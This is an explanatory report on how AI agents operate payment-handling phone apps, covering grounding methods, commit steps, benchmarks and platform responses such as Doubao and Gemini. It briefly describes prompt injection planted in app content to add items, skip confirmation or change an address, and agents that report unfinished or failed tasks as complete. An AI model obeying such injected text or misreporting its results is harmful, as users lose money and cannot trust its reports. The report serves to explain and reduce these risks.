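# Reliability of AI agents that operate payment-handling phone apps

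## How an agent orders and pays through a phone app

A phone agent is a program that operates a phone's apps for a user, through the same screens the user would tap. It runs on a language model or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent opens an app, taps, scrolls and types until it has filled a basket, requested a ride or prepared a transfer. It then either stops or goes on to make the payment. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, put such an agent on a phone in December 2025, and Google added one to Android phones in 2026.

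When an agent operates a delivery app, a wrong tap can charge a card. Someone then has to notice the charge, work out how it happened and try to get the money back, whereas a user can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot.

### The loop

A phone agent repeats a cycle of observing the screen, proposing an action and executing it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, reverse-engineered nine agents and derived a general workflow built around this cycle. The agent first breaks the request into smaller tasks, then repeats the cycle, and finally judges whether it has met the goal.

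An agent can observe a screen through a screenshot or through the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that the phone's operating system provides for assistive software such as screen readers. With a screenshot, either text recognition finds the words and a second model locates the icons, or a single vision-language model processes the whole image. An entry in the accessibility tree can give an element's type, text and position, and whether it responds to a tap. Several of the nine agents use both the screenshot and the tree.

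Next, the model uses the goal, the current screen and often a record of earlier steps to propose an action, such as "tap Checkout". Turning that proposal into the exact element or coordinates on the current screen is called grounding, and an agent can propose the right action and still tap the wrong place. Some agents use the model only to interpret the request and then follow a script that a programmer wrote in advance, an approach that Wu and colleagues found especially among phone makers' own agents. A script is predictable but covers only the tasks someone thought of. A model that chooses each step can handle an unfamiliar app, but it can also do things in the app that nobody planned for.

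Execution is the simplest part. The agent taps, swipes or types text. Some agents skip a few taps by using a deep link, which opens a particular page inside an app directly. After the action, the agent typically sends the new screen and the original goal to the model, which checks whether the action had the intended effect. The full sequence of screens and actions in one task is called the trajectory.

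### Two pizzas for at most $40

A user might ask an agent, "Order two margherita pizzas from restaurant R to my home, for at most $40." The details vary by app, but the agent typically takes the following steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the app | Launches the delivery app, with the user already signed in | A look-alike app, or another family member's account |
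| 2. Set the address | Selects "Home" among the saved addresses | Wrong address: the app has kept the office from the last order |
| 3. Find the restaurant | Searches for R and opens its page | Wrong payee: another branch, or a restaurant with nearly the same name |
| 4. Choose the dish | Taps the margherita and a size | Wrong item: the dish next to it, a larger size, a paid extra left ticked |
| 5. Set the quantity | Raises the number to two and adds the pizzas to the basket | Wrong quantity: a tap that did not register, or one that registered twice |
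| 6. Open the basket | Reads the items and the subtotal | Leftovers from an earlier order that the user never finished |
| 7. Go to checkout | Reads the fees, tip, payment method and total | Wrong price: the total has passed $40, or the app has selected the wrong card |
| **8. Tap "Place order" (commit step)** | Makes the order and the charge take effect | Any mistake still standing from steps 1 to 7 now costs money |
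| 9. Wait for the result | Watches for the order screen | Duplicate order: the screen is slow and the agent taps again |
| 10. Read the receipt | Reports the outcome to the user | A report of success after a failed payment, or of failure after a successful one |

The commit step is the action that makes an order, payment or transfer take effect, after earlier steps have prepared it. Its button may not be labeled "pay". In a ride-hailing app, the tap that requests the car usually commits the user, although the charge may come only after the ride. A one-tap "Reorder" or "Buy now" button can combine several of the steps above. An agent that treats only the payment page as dangerous will miss these commit steps.

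Google warns in its help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that items may remain in the cart if the user does not complete an order that the agent prepared. If a user abandons an order for two pizzas on Monday and makes the same request on Friday, the agent may reach checkout with four pizzas even if it does every step correctly.

The price limit can be hard to apply. Suppose each pizza costs $15, delivery $4 and the service fee $3. The total is $37, which is within the limit. If the app adds a $5 tip by default, the total becomes $42. The agent must know to read the final total, not the basket subtotal, and must decide whether "at most $40" covers the tip, which the user did not specify. "My home" is also ambiguous when the app holds two addresses under similar labels. The agent can't resolve either ambiguity by tapping more accurately.

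Google lists these likely mistakes for Gemini: tapping the wrong button or item, adding the wrong quantity, forgetting an item, completing a purchase without permission, and reporting a task as done when it is not. They overlap heavily with those in the table, but Google does not say how often they happen.

Builders can add checks before and after an agent's actions. A pre-action check examines a proposed action before the agent executes it. Before the agent taps "Place order", for example, the check could compare the dish, count, address and total on the checkout page with the request. A post-action check examines the resulting screen or account state, for instance by looking for exactly one new order in the order history. A guardrail is a component separate from the agent that can allow or block each proposed action. Any of these can fail in two ways. A missed error (false negative) is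 a wrong action that the check lets through, such as an order for the wrong number of pizzas. A false alarm (false positive) is a correct action that the check flags or blocks, such as a correct order that is never placed.

The user can also act as a check. In a confirmation, the user explicitly approves a stated action before the agent executes it. In a takeover, the agent stops and the user performs the sensitive step personally. After a confirmation, the agent still makes the tap that spends the money in step 8, and it can make that tap wrongly.

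Prompt injection is text or images in the environment that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. A mild case would be a menu description containing an instruction for AI assistants to add a large drink to every order. Google lists worse cases, including a hidden instruction that makes the agent place an order without confirmation or change the delivery address. A compensatable action is one that nobody can reverse directly but that another action can offset. For example, once a restaurant has baked a duplicate pair of pizzas, it can't undo the order, but it can refund it. A transfer to the wrong person is harder to offset, because recovering the money may depend on a stranger's willingness to return it.

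### Who holds the controls of the phone

Phone agents differ in how they reach the screen, and Wu and colleagues sort them into three types on that basis.

Phone makers build the first type into the operating system, as Honor does with its YOYO assistant and Vivo with its Blue Heart assistant. These agents have privileges that ordinary apps lack, so they can generate system-level touch events without using the accessibility functions. Third-party agents, such as AutoGLM from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, are ordinary apps that the user installs. They have only Android's normal permissions and rely mainly on the accessibility functions to read other apps' screens and tap in them. The third type consists of research and development frameworks, such as Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and Tencent's AppAgent. They run on a computer and control a connected phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a programmers'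 tool for sending commands to a phone.

Wu and colleagues compared four commercial agents and five research frameworks. All four commercial agents included some form of user intervention, but AutoDroid was the only research framework that did. The other four frameworks had no built-in point at which a person would approve a payment or take over, so a success rate measured on one of them reflects an agent running alone.

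Google now has an official version of the built-in type, which its developer guide *Android Computer Control* describes as a framework open only to assistants that come preloaded on the phone. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and the system allows one active session at a time. The first time the assistant tries to use an app, a system dialog asks the user for permission. The system then runs the app on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant captures screenshots, infers the next action and sends taps, swipes and text. The assistant can hand control to the user, or the user can take it. Google suggests handing over control so the user can confirm transactions, but it says only that the assistant "can" do this, and the guide mentions no rule that would make Android itself stop the assistant from pressing a payment button.

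### Tapping the screen or calling the service

An agent can also act without using the screen if the service offers a connector, which is a defined function that a program calls directly with the details of the request filled in. Many services offer connectors or could offer them. On Android, AppFunctions lets a developer declare what an app can do, so that an assistant can find the function and run it on the phone. In February, McCullough (2026), who runs Android's developer products at Google, presented AppFunctions alongside screen automation in *The Intelligent OS*, and described screen automation as the way to reach apps that have no such integration yet. A service can also expose functions from its own servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools.

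If the delivery app had a function that took a restaurant, a list of dishes with quantities, and an address, grounding would no longer be a problem. The agent could not tap the neighbouring dish by accident, mistake a pop-up for the checkout page, or fail to find a button that the app's designers had moved.

A connector would not prevent errors of understanding. The agent could still misjudge what the $40 covers, or enter the wrong branch of restaurant R, the number three, or the old address, and the function would place the order as entered. If the reply to the first call is lost and the agent calls again, it may order twice, unless the developer has built the service to recognise a repeated request. A connector does give the developer a natural place to add such protections, along with a maximum price that the service itself enforces. But the user can no longer watch the order take shape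 on a familiar screen and notice if something looks wrong.

The two routes also differ in who is in control. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, developers are fully in control with AppFunctions and MCP, while the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. The user does not choose between the routes. Google says that Gemini uses a connected app when one can complete the task, and that screen automation does not work on apps available through a connection.

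Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, reported that Google's own connected services worked perfectly, but found screen automation in third-party apps "surprisingly less frustrating to use" than third-party connectors. This is one reviewer's impression from a few errands, though a connector's usefulness does depend on which functions its developer chose to expose.

Connectors can also let an agent complete the commit step. Google's help page for agentic checkout describes an AI agent that buys the product with the payment method the user has selected in Google Pay. When an agent works through the app's screen instead, Google has so far had it stop before that step.

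### Gemini stops at the payment

McCullough announced Gemini's screen automation on 25 February 2026 as a beta feature for the Samsung Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, covering food delivery, groceries and rides in the United States and Korea. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that the rollout began in March with six apps, including Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks, and that Google spoke of more than 40 in July. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people* that Google extended the feature to the United Kingdom, India and Japan on 10 November, still as a beta and for adults only.

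Siddiqui found the list of permitted apps that Google sends to phones. On 12 November it held 114 apps, eight more than two days earlier, and phones on an experimental version of Android received 20 further test entries. Each entry pairs an app's system name with its signing certificate, so only the official version from Google's Play Store qualifies. This removes most of the risk of a look-alike app in step 1 of the pizza order. Gemini cannot operate apps outside the list. In India, for example, it can order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list but did not yet support direct automation. A closed list makes reliability easier to judge, because an agent can be tested on every app it will meet.

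Two journalists, Siddiqui and Singh, have described using Gemini for real orders. Siddiqui asked it for a dish from a nearby restaurant on Zomato. It got out of a stray settings screen, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion size and added the food to the cart, along with a free dessert. It then stopped and asked him to finish the payment. Singh had it compare Uber prices, add groceries on Blinkit and repeat an old coffee order on Zomato. The groceries and coffee took "a bit of back-and-forth", and Gemini again left the payment to him. These few errands are too small a sample to establish an error rate. But Siddiqui had not asked for the dessert, which happened to be free, so his order does show why the basket needs checking.

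Google's statements differ on how firmly Gemini stops before payment. On *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page in its shop, Google promises that Gemini never spends the user's money or finalises a booking until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. On the help page, Google says that Gemini "may" pause and ask the user to take control for finalising transactions. It also lists a purchase without permission among the possible mistakes and holds the user responsible for unexpected results, including purchases. The help page is the better guide for anyone relying on the feature. Google intends Gemini to stop before payment, and both testers saw it do so, but the stop is not guaranteed. Even when Gemini does stop, the order can still go to a wrong address if the user fails to notice the error on the final page.

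### Doubao and the apps that refuse

An agent can also fail because the app's owner blocks it, as happened to ByteDance. In early December 2025, the company and the phone maker ZTE released a preview of the Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153 phone. A user could ask it to compare prices for a product across shopping apps and order the cheapest. HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制* reports that the assistant already asked users to complete payment and other sensitive steps by hand.

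Within days, the large platforms blocked ByteDance's assistant. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that users who ran WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, through the assistant saw a warning about an abnormal login environment and were logged out. According to Dawn, Alibaba and JD.com also restricted access, and ByteDance then disabled the tool in some situations, including those involving payments.

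A consumer version followed on 14 September 2026, with a beta feature for operating other apps, as Ma (2026) reported in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. This time ByteDance published a protocol that lets app owners declare whether they allow screen automation. 萬 explains the rules in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*. For the first 30 days, the assistant would in principle operate only apps whose owners had explicitly agreed. After that, ByteDance began to open up apps whose owners had not refused, in stages according to risk. Owners can also set finer limits, such as forbidding the assistant to read sensitive pages or simulate typing.

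Most of the big apps refused. When the 30 days ended on 14 October, the list of refusals held 155 apps, including 66 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates. Apps from Meituan, whose business includes food delivery, were also on the list, so a request for two pizzas through Meituan would end at step 1. 萬 sees two motives. Shopping platforms earn money from search rankings and advertising, which lose their value if an assistant does the choosing, and ByteDance competes with them in that business. Banks and telephone companies worry about account security and liability. The commercial motive also exists outside China. When Google launched its own feature, Jacobs noted in *Google ships the AI assistant Apple promised but hasn't delivered* that people in the industry already spoke of the "DoorDash problem", the conflict between automation and businesses that depend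 on users opening the app themselves.

On 21 October ByteDance went further and restricted its Doubao phone assistant's operation of banking, payment, online finance and credit apps. Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* cites three reasons from people in the industry: an agent that reads the screen may see verification codes, a mistaken transfer or securities trade may be hard to reverse, and there are no mature rules for dividing a loss between the bank, the user and the technology company. By then the list of refusals had grown to 166 apps.

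An app's defences may react even when the agent is idle. In late September, players of Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* on the new Doubao phone were forced offline for an "abnormal" device environment. ByteDance's team said the assistant had not touched the game, and a reporter was banned for one minute with the assistant's phone operation switched off, according to World Journal's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉*. Tencent had not yet explained the cause. A forced logout between steps 8 and 9 of a payment would leave an agent unable to see whether the order went through, the situation in which duplicate orders arise.

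Other Chinese companies arrange access with the app owners first. According to World Journal's *中國AI代理熱 引爆平台生態戰*, Alibaba's Qwen assistant uses authorised interfaces to call Alibaba's own services, including the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay, and the start-up StepFun has signed agreements with nearly a hundred companies for its STEPX Neo phone. The newspaper calls Alibaba's route safer, citing its complete audit log, but gives no error rates for either route.

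### Siri takes the connector route

Apple has built its new Siri around connectors. According to MacRumors' June 2026 guide, *Siri AI in iOS 27*, Siri can act inside an app only if the app's developer has added support. Developers do this through App Intents, Apple's framework for declaring what an app can do. Apple (2026) also links App Intents to Siri's awareness of what is on the screen. Siri can therefore use the screen as context for a request, but it acts by calling a function that the developer has written.

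Until November, only a limited group of outside developers could integrate their apps with Siri AI. Apple then opened the integration to every developer in a preview of iOS 27.3, with placing orders and booking reservations among the intended uses, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026). UA.News' *Apple opens Siri AI to third-party apps*, citing The Verge, relays Apple's example of a user who has already called a car and asks Siri to change the pickup address. If Siri passes on the wrong street, it could send the car to the wrong place. App Store submissions for the new integrations open in the spring of 2027, so for most apps, ordering through Siri is still something for developers to test.

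## Finding the right control on the screen

At step 5 of the pizza order, the agent has restaurant R's menu open and has already decided to add a margherita. It still has to tap the "+" beside that dish and not one of the identical "+" buttons above and below it. Suppose the screen is 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high and shows these three dishes, with positions counted from the top left corner:

| No. | Dish | Price | "+" button, left to right | "+" button, top to bottom |
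|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marinara | $13 | 930–1020 | 640–730 |
| 2 | Margherita | $15 | 930–1020 | 860–950 |
| 3 | Margherita with buffalo mozzarella | $19 | 930–1020 | 1080–1170 |

Each button is a square 90 pixels wide, and the centres of neighbouring buttons are 220 pixels apart. If the agent taps the lowest "+" for one of the two pizzas, the order comes to $41, a dollar over the limit, including $4 for delivery and a $3 service fee. If it taps the top one, the order costs $35, and checking only the price would not reveal the mistake.

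### Picking from the accessibility tree

An agent that works from the accessibility tree can select a button without judging where it is on the screen. A program turns the tree into a text list, the model answers with the number of an entry, and the program taps inside the box recorded for that entry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AutoTask, an open-source agent of this kind, in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*. AutoTask rewrites the tree as simplified HTML and gives the elements identifiers. It keeps the original nesting, so the list still shows which "+" is in the same row as which dish.

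The method depends on the app describing its own controls. If the developer didn't label the "+" buttons and the program flattens the tree into a plain list, the model receives an identical "button" entry for each one. A menu that the app draws itself, as games do, may have no entries. The tree can also contain elements that are hidden or off the screen, so an agent may choose a dish that isn't visible to the user.

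An agent's own overlay can hide controls from it. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that users install as an Android app and that shows its progress in an overlay on top of the other app. While the overlay could receive touches, Android marked almost everything beneath it as invisible, and the tree of screen elements kept only 2 of 63. Letting touches pass through the overlay raised the count to 62.

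### Numbers drawn on the screenshot

In a second method, used by AppAgent, the program draws a number on the screenshot over every control it has found. The model replies with a number, and the program taps the matching control. The model gets the layout and the icons, which a text list lacks, and still does not have to produce a position.

The program needs a box for each control before it can number them, and it takes the boxes from the accessibility tree or from a vision model that detects controls. A control that neither source finds gets no number, so the agent cannot choose it. On a crowded menu, the numbers may also cover the small icons they are meant to identify. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of annotation complex and unreliable.

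### Predicting coordinates

In the third method, the model receives the plain screenshot and an instruction such as "tap the plus beside the margherita", and returns a point, such as (975, 905). This method needs neither a tree nor a detector, so in principle it works on any app that a person can see. According to the overview in *HyMobileAgent* (2026), SeeClick and UGround showed that models trained on enough screenshots can match or beat methods that rely on the app's own element structure. A variant called GUI-Actor marks the patches of the image that belong to the target instead of writing out coordinates.

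A predicted point may not land on the intended control, however. It can fall between two buttons or on the wrong one, and small, tightly packed targets leave the least room for error. To reduce such misses, *GUI-Lens* (2026) presents a method in which the model first narrows the screenshot to a smaller region and then searches the cropped image for the target. Ying and colleagues found a different error. When a prompt mixed pixel positions with positions on a normalised scale, the model copied pixel values where it should have used the scale.

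All three methods can fail on payment screens. Android lets an app mark a window as secure, which keeps its contents out of screenshots. Recent versions also let an app hide chosen elements from accessibility services that are not tools for disabled users. An agent that receives a blank image at checkout can't read the total, and it should hand control to the user instead of tapping where the button usually is.

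### When a tap counts as correct

*UI-Zoomer* (2026) states the usual rule for scoring grounding, which is that a prediction is correct if the point falls inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle around the control. For the margherita, the point must lie between 930 and 1020 across and between 860 and 950 down.

| Predicted point | Where it lands | Score | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
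| (1000, 940) | Near the corner of the right "+" | Correct | Adds a margherita |
| (975, 970) | 20 pixels below the right "+" | Wrong | Opens the dish's page, or does nothing |
| (975, 1090) | On the next "+" down | Wrong | Adds the $19 pizza |

The benchmark scores the second and third points the same, although only tapping the third puts the wrong product in the basket. A builder can therefore tell from a 95% result that one tap in twenty misses, but not how many of those misses would lead to the wrong purchase.

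Looser scoring rules are worse for testing whether an agent finds the right control. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) scored agents against recordings of real phone use and accepted any click whose distance from the recorded position was within 14% of the screen's diagonal. On the pizza menu that distance is about 368 pixels, so a tap on either neighbouring "+" would count as correct. This tolerance can be reasonable for judging whether an agent broadly follows a person's route through an app, but it can't show whether the agent orders the right dish.

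### Benchmark results in 2026

Most current grounding benchmarks do not test phones. Of the four common ones that *FocusUI* (2026) lists, only ScreenSpot-V2 includes phone screens, and its 1,272 examples also cover desktop computers and the web. ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision use only desktop screens. ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well models locate very small controls, using 1,581 examples from 23 professional programs.

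| System | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 93.2% |
| GroundAnything | 95.6% | 76.0% |
| Seg2Click-9B | 94.1% | 55.2% |

The scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from *GroundingPI* (2026), and the others from *GroundAnything* (2026) and *Seg2Click* (2026), which present smaller specialised models. On ScreenSpot-V2 the three models score within four points of each other, but on the small desktop controls their scores differ by up to 38 points. A high score on ordinary screens is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on dense ones. Model size matters more for icons than for text. In *Seg2Click*, replacing a model with 0.8 billion parameters with one with 9 billion raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 10.9 points overall and 16.7 points on icons.

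Separate figures for phone screens are scarcer. *GUI-Lens*, using GPT-5.5, reports 98.3% accuracy on text targets and 94.8% on icons in the mobile part of ScreenSpot-V2. The icon figure is the relevant one for a "+" button, and it means a miss about once in 19 taps. *GUI-C²* (2026) reports 88.2% on the same mobile part for a model with 3 billion parameters, or a miss about once in eight or nine taps. The choice of model makes a large difference, which matters to anyone hoping to run a small one on the phone itself.

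In these benchmarks, the requested control usually exists. But if the margherita has sold out, the menu may show no "+" beside it, and the right answer is not to tap. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) presents a benchmark of 6,166 examples in English and Chinese across web, phone and desktop screens, and some of its instructions have no valid target. The best score on this benchmark in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) is 80.1%, for the report's own 27-billion-parameter model. That score combines possible and impossible instructions across all three types of screen, so it can't be compared with the mobile figures above.

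At 97.9% accuracy per tap, an order that takes ten taps would have no misses about 81% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a model that misreads one "+" is likely to misread the next. An agent can also often recover from a miss that only opened the wrong page, so the share of orders that succeed may differ from 81%.

### Controls that are missing from the tree

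Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called DailyDroid to find out where phone agents fail. It has 75 everyday tasks, at three levels of difficulty, in 25 Android apps such as Maps, Spotify, Reddit and Calendar. They ran every task twice on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, once with only text from the accessibility tree and once with the same text plus a screenshot, for a total of 300 trials. They left out payments and other irreversible actions.

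GPT-4o completed 20 tasks with text only and 24 with the screenshot added, and o4-mini completed 22 and 25. With a single run per task, differences of three or four tasks could easily be chance. Adding screenshots raised the average cost of the model calls about 25-fold. Both models are now old, so their success rates of around 30% are weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

The list of failures is more useful than the success rates. It separates breakdowns that ended a run early from errors that surfaced later, but several causes appear in both groups. The table combines both groups and both models, for a total of 150 runs for each kind of input.

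| Cause of failure | Text only | Text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not obtain the app's interface | 52 | 52 |
| It obtained the interface but could not identify the needed element | 13 | 13 |
| The app's design was ambiguous or counter-intuitive | 5 | 5 |
| It identified the right action but failed to carry it out | 12 | 8 |
| The model understood the screen but chose a wrong action | 17 | 10 |
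| It failed to recognise a mistake or the end of the task | 4 | 3 |
| It reached the limit of ten steps | 3 | 8 |
| The task was impossible or ambiguous | 2 | 2 |
| **All failures** | **108** | **101** |

Screenshots helped the models choose the right control. In one task, the agent had to end a phone call and could not find the hang-up button from text alone, but the red icon was obvious in the screenshot. Screenshots did not help with the largest group of failures, because AutoTask could act only on elements in the tree. Several times, the model correctly identified the next step from the screenshot but had no element to tap. Zhang and colleagues tested screenshots only with an agent that taps through the tree, not with one that predicts coordinates, which could at least have tried to tap the visible button.

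How often this happens will depend on the software. AutoTask converts the tree by fixed rules, and its tests ran on an emulator with Android 11, an old version. The researchers tried a newer emulator but went back because the accessibility service could not fetch detailed trees for most of the system's own apps. A builder should measure this by opening the menu, basket and checkout pages of each app the agent will use and counting how many visible controls appear in the tree with a usable label.

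Zhang and colleagues recommend text access over screenshots because the results were similar and a screenshot can expose much more private information. That is sensible where the accessibility tree is complete. But if the "+" buttons have no labels, an agent without a screenshot loses its best way of telling them apart.

### Coati's list of possible taps

Coati combines these methods. The part of the program that runs on the phone, which Ying and colleagues call the host, uses the accessibility tree if it contains enough labelled, visible elements that respond to taps. If it doesn't, a vision model converts the screenshot into a list of elements with their positions, and text recognition adds words that the model missed.

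The host builds a finite list of candidate actions from this parsed screen. The candidates are to tap or otherwise operate one of the elements, scroll, go back, open an app, wait, mark the task complete, or pass the step to a larger model. On the fast route, a small model called the selector picks one candidate and gives a confidence score, and the host carries out the action at that element's bounds. The selector never generates coordinates, so it cannot aim at the gap between two "+" buttons, though it may still pick the wrong one.

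The larger model takes over when the selector asks for help, when fast actions keep failing, or when a step leads into another app. Otherwise, Coati decides whether to trust the selector by its confidence and by whether the choice heads for the goal or explores an unfamiliar app. The user can set one of three modes:

| Mode | Choices that head for the goal | Exploratory choices | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
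| Fast | Fast route, at any confidence | Fast route above 0.4 | Fast route |
| Balanced (default) | Fast route, at any confidence | Fast route above 0.6 | Larger model |
| Accurate | Fast route from 0.8 | Larger model | Larger model |

Once the menu is open, tapping the margherita's "+" moves toward the goal, so in the default mode the fast route would make that tap even if the selector's confidence were 0.3. The accurate mode looks like the better starting point for an order that costs money. However, Ying and colleagues tested the fast route only in the balanced and fast modes, so the accurate mode's speed and error rate are unknown.

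On seven everyday tasks in an emulator, such as setting an alarm or creating a contact, the fast route cut the median time from 64 to 39 seconds with comparable success. On a real phone, Coati completed all 27 runs of nine tasks, compared with 26 when the larger model handled every step. The mean time fell from 137.5 to 105.2 seconds, and the fast route handled 81% of the steps. This result is encouraging, but an agent that fails one time in ten would still complete all 27 runs about 6% of the time.

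One of their tests closely resembles the pizza menu. A marketplace app showed 40 listings, each with the same "Favorite", "Compare" and "Hide" controls, and the agent had to add six named listings to the comparison list. The larger model planned the operation once. The host then repeated it on each matching row, recording a row as done only after the target had changed. This succeeded in all five runs and took 57 seconds on average. Having the larger model decide every step also succeeded in all five runs but took 309 seconds. When the selector had to manage such tasks without the host's loop, it failed, either scrolling past the first rows or stopping after one item.

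The design is only as accurate as the bounds in the list. The app supplies these bounds when Coati reads them from the tree, but another model estimates them when Coati has to parse a screenshot. Ying and colleagues tested these estimates on 14 screens, ten of which came from custom-drawn, Flutter, video or streaming apps. The estimated tap point fell inside the true element for only 26.4% of elements, and for 32.0% after correction with text recognition. This is far below the scores of 95% or more on ScreenSpot-V2, partly because listing everything on a screen is harder than finding one named target, as the benchmark requires. Coati still completed all six phone runs on custom-drawn screens, but it needed more steps than the larger model did alone.

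An order can still be wrong when every tap lands on a real control. In one phone run, Coati had to set a painted "+" counter on an order form to three copies. Every tap had landed on a real control, but the selector left the counter at two, filled in the rest of the form and chose "Submit order". Before a tap like that, Coati has a model check once whether the screen shows every value the task requires. The check found two copies instead of three, and the larger model then tapped "+" once more.

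Ying and colleagues switched off Coati's fast route for its best-known result, 86.5% success over three trials of the 116 tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, so that result is not evidence for the candidate list. In those trials, 16 of the 299 attempts that Coati declared complete (5.4%) had in fact failed. In a single trial without Coati's checks on results, 9 of 112 had failed (8.0%), but these counts are too small to establish a difference between the two rates.

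### The same request on different users' phones

A delivery app shows each customer their own suggestions, past orders and saved addresses, so two customers rarely see the same screen. In their October 2026 study, Park and colleagues tested whether an agent that succeeds for one user also succeeds for another. They created ten simulated users and filled ten simulated apps, including Alipay, WeChat and Spotify, with content to match each user's interests, without changing the apps' structure.

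Each of the 30 basic tasks, such as opening a particular transaction in Alipay's billing history, came in four versions, because the target was either an item that every user had or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either named it by its visible label or only described it. This gave 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in all. The six agents that attempted them were built on open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, so the results describe models much smaller than the leading ones.

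The agents succeeded in 50.0% of the tasks on average, with rates for individual users ranging from 43.8% to 53.1%. Success was much less consistent across users than these averages suggest. Depending on the agent, only 16.7% to 25.8% of the 120 task versions worked for all ten users. A successful order on a developer's own phone is therefore weak evidence that the same order will work on a customer's.

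Park and colleagues divided the tasks into smaller goals to see where the agents went wrong. On screens that looked the same for everyone, the agents completed 74.6% to 86.2% of the goals they got to. On screens with content specific to the user, they completed 65.4% to 71.0%, an average drop of 12.1 percentage points.

In many failures on the user-specific screens, the agent chose the wrong item, more often before the right one had come into view. In one case, the agent had to find a named Reddit post but opened one with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, it opened the wrong video even though the right one was visible in the same list. A grounding benchmark's point-in-box score would not reveal such errors, because an agent can choose the wrong item and still tap it accurately.

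The wording of a request mattered more than whether it referred to the user's own content. The agents succeeded in 59.3% of tasks that named the target and 40.7% of tasks that described it, so "two margherita pizzas" is probably a safer request than "my usual pizzas". They succeeded less often with items from the user's own content (46.6%) than with items everyone had (53.5%), but this difference was not statistically significant at the level of whole tasks.

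The study has no food delivery app, and none of its tasks makes a payment. Park and colleagues analysed 103,199 steps recorded on real phones from 83 users and found that success was 4.9 points lower when the screen contained user-specific text. However, the tasks differed as well as the screens, and this analysis used the 14% tolerance for clicks, so the simulated apps provide stronger evidence.

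Training can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt the same tasks for different users and rewarded it for succeeding on the user-specific screens. After this training, the model succeeded 64.5% of the time for the ten test users, compared with 55.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. It completed 27.5% of task versions for all ten users, compared with 20.0%. The researchers had used earlier results from those ten users to select the training tasks, and they call this part of the study exploratory.

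### Adding the second pizza

On restaurant R's menu, "Margherita" is also the beginning of "Margherita with buffalo mozzarella". If only the $19 buffalo mozzarella pizza is visible, an agent that matches names loosely will choose it, much as an agent in Park and colleagues' study accepted a post with a similar title. The agent should find the row named exactly "Margherita", scrolling if necessary, before tapping the "+" in that row. If the tree lists the buttons without labels, the program that builds the list can add the dish's name to each button's entry, so that the model chooses between "+, Margherita" and "+, Marinara".

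The first tap on a button may change the layout. In many delivery apps, tapping "+" to add a pizza turns the button into a small counter with "−" on the left, the number in the middle and "+" on the right. An agent that taps the same point again may hit the number or the "−", so it needs to read the screen again and find the new bounds of the "+" before adding a second pizza. A banner that loads late can also cause a wrong tap by pushing every row down after the agent has taken its screenshot.

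The app may also ignore a tap in the right place. Ying and colleagues found that some lists do not respond to taps generated through Android's accessibility functions, and that one app dropped presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after launch. If a tap on a list item leaves the screen unchanged, Coati triggers the element's own click function instead. On a slow menu, the first tap may have registered without yet changing the screen, in which case the click would add another pizza. The agent can wait until the counter stops changing before it tries again. It should then check the basket, where two margheritas at $15 each should give a subtotal of $30.

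## Choosing the next action when screens change or mislead

With two margheritas in the basket and a subtotal of $30, the agent could open the basket, keep scrolling, wait for the page to settle or declare the task finished. It could do any of these without a grounding error, but only opening the basket moves the order forward.

### An action's type and arguments

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) write the model's choice of an action at each step in a form that amounts to

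aₜ = π(q, Iₜ, Hₜ)

where q is the user's request, Iₜ the screenshot at step t, Hₜ the history of earlier steps, π the model and aₜ the action.

An action has a type and usually some arguments. The types in *OpenMobile-2* (2026) are click, long press, swipe, type, answer, press a system button such as Back, wait, and terminate. A click needs a position, typing needs text, and terminating needs a status of success or failure. An agent can choose the wrong type, such as swiping when it should click, or the right type with a wrong argument, such as typing the wrong number into the quantity field.

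The history is often short. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), it is a fixed-size window of the model's own most recent responses. By checkout, the step in which the agent selected the "Home" address may have dropped out of the window, leaving the agent to rely on the address shown on the checkout page. A misreading that is still in the window can also do harm, because the model may treat its earlier statement as fact.

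### Imitation first, then rewards

Developers usually start by training the model to imitate recorded trajectories, cut into single steps. For each step, the model gets the request, the history and the screen, and training raises the probability it assigns to the recorded response. Training does this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens in that response, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If "tap the basket" were a single token, the loss would be 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

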